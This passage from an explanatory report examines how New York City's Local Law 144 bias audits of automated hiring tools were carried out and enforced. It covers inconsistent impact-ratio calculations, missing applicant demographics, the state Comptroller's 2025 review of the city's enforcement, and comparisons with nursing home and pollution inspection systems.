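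When an audit pooled data from several employers, it was hard to tell whose hiring it described. An employer that already uses a tool can rely on pooled data only if it has contributed its own records, but the rules set no minimum share. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. A reader of JetBlue's report could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

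Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. The rules require dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, and such inconsistencies can arise even with a simple formula if nobody checks how auditors apply it.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues found a much lower share, nine in 386, but they counted individual ratios rather than audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. The later study also covered another year of audits.

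In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, which makes the ratios less certain. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered those whose race or sex was known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing information could change each ratio. If *s* of the *n* applicants known to be in a group were selected, and the race or sex of *x* more applicants is unknown, the group's selection rate could be as low as *s / (n + x)* or as high as *(s + x) / (n + x)*.

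Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 36 / 150, or 24%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected those same 50 women, the rate would be 57% and the ratio 1.43.

Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure was 28%. A ratio slightly above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence when many applicants are missing from the calculation, though neither figure measures how many tools discriminate.

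Some companies drew confident conclusions anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured biases did not influence its screening, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which a tool had failed them. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have kept any failed audits private.

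### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how the city enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these violations involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports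 in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several of them, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 companies also came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits, so they weren't a random sample. An employer that ignored the law completely would not have been on either list.

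The department had a formal workbook for assessing compliance and could have consulted the city's technology office. It used neither in these reviews, though they might have helped it find more.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

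Applicants may struggle to complain even if their call gets through. The department asks for the name and type of the tool, but the employer's notice does not have to include the name. An applicant who received no notice may not know the employer used software at all, so the worst violations may produce the fewest complaints.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, get technical advice, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and include interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

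However, the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. The lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance is not very reassuring, because the department was still relying on a complaints system that often failed.

Sources disagree about whether the department may look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say the law does not give it this power, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller believes it does. The law's enforcement section lets the city go to court to correct violations and does not mention complaints.

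### Enforcement since the audit

The department now has more capacity to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

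These are signs that enforcement may increase, but no known public source reports a fine under Local Law 144 since the Comptroller's audit. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Has the law reduced discrimination?

Nobody knows what effect the audits have had. Researchers would need to follow the same tools over time or compare employers that had audits with similar ones that did not, and the published audits are poorly suited to either. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use applicants from the same period as the year before, so they could not be used to measure change. Without version numbers, the team could not tell whether the vendor had altered the tool. Some employers had also replaced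 their old report with the new one at the same web address.

If an employer stops using a tool and recruiters take over the screening, discrimination could rise or fall, depending on whether the recruiters are more or less biased than the software. The law does not require comparable figures for decisions made by people.

Even a clear answer would apply only to hiring and promotion, and only to gaps between sexes, races and ethnic groups. A hospital could miss the same share of deteriorating patients in every group and have perfect impact ratios while many patients died. The city also let employers decide whether the law covered them and rarely checked, so the law's poor record does not show that compulsory audits would fail under a regulator with more resources and a clear list of deployers.

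### The same system without inspectors

Local Law 144 and nursing home inspections both require a regular outside check, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Nursing home inspections | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a check | Every home that takes Medicare or Medicaid money | Employers that decide they are covered |
| Who chooses the auditor | The state agency | The employer or the software vendor |
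| What the auditor examines | Residents, staff and records, on site | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
| What counts as a bad result | Failure to meet federal standards | The law sets no pass mark |
| Where results appear | One federal website | Each employer's own website |

The most basic problem may be that New York City has no register of employers that use the software. The city doesn't know how many employers need an audit, so it cannot count the missing ones the way CMS can count overdue inspections. A larger budget would help the department examine the audits it can find, but would not by itself identify the employers using the software.

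The way employers obtain their audits creates the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system of pollution audits. In Gujarat, researchers repeated the auditors' measurements. Nobody in New York has done the equivalent by recalculating a sample of ratios from employers' original records, so there is no direct evidence of how often New York's audits are wrong.

In both systems, a second review found more problems than the first. The Comptroller's review most resembles GAO's rereading of old inspection reports, because the Comptroller's staff examined audits that the city had already seen. The city therefore could not blame its misses on an unlucky sample or on changes since its review. In federal comparative inspections, a second team also enters the home and gathers its own evidence. To do the same in New York, a second auditor would need to see employers' applicant records and find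 out how recruiters used the scores, including at employers that say the law does not apply to them.
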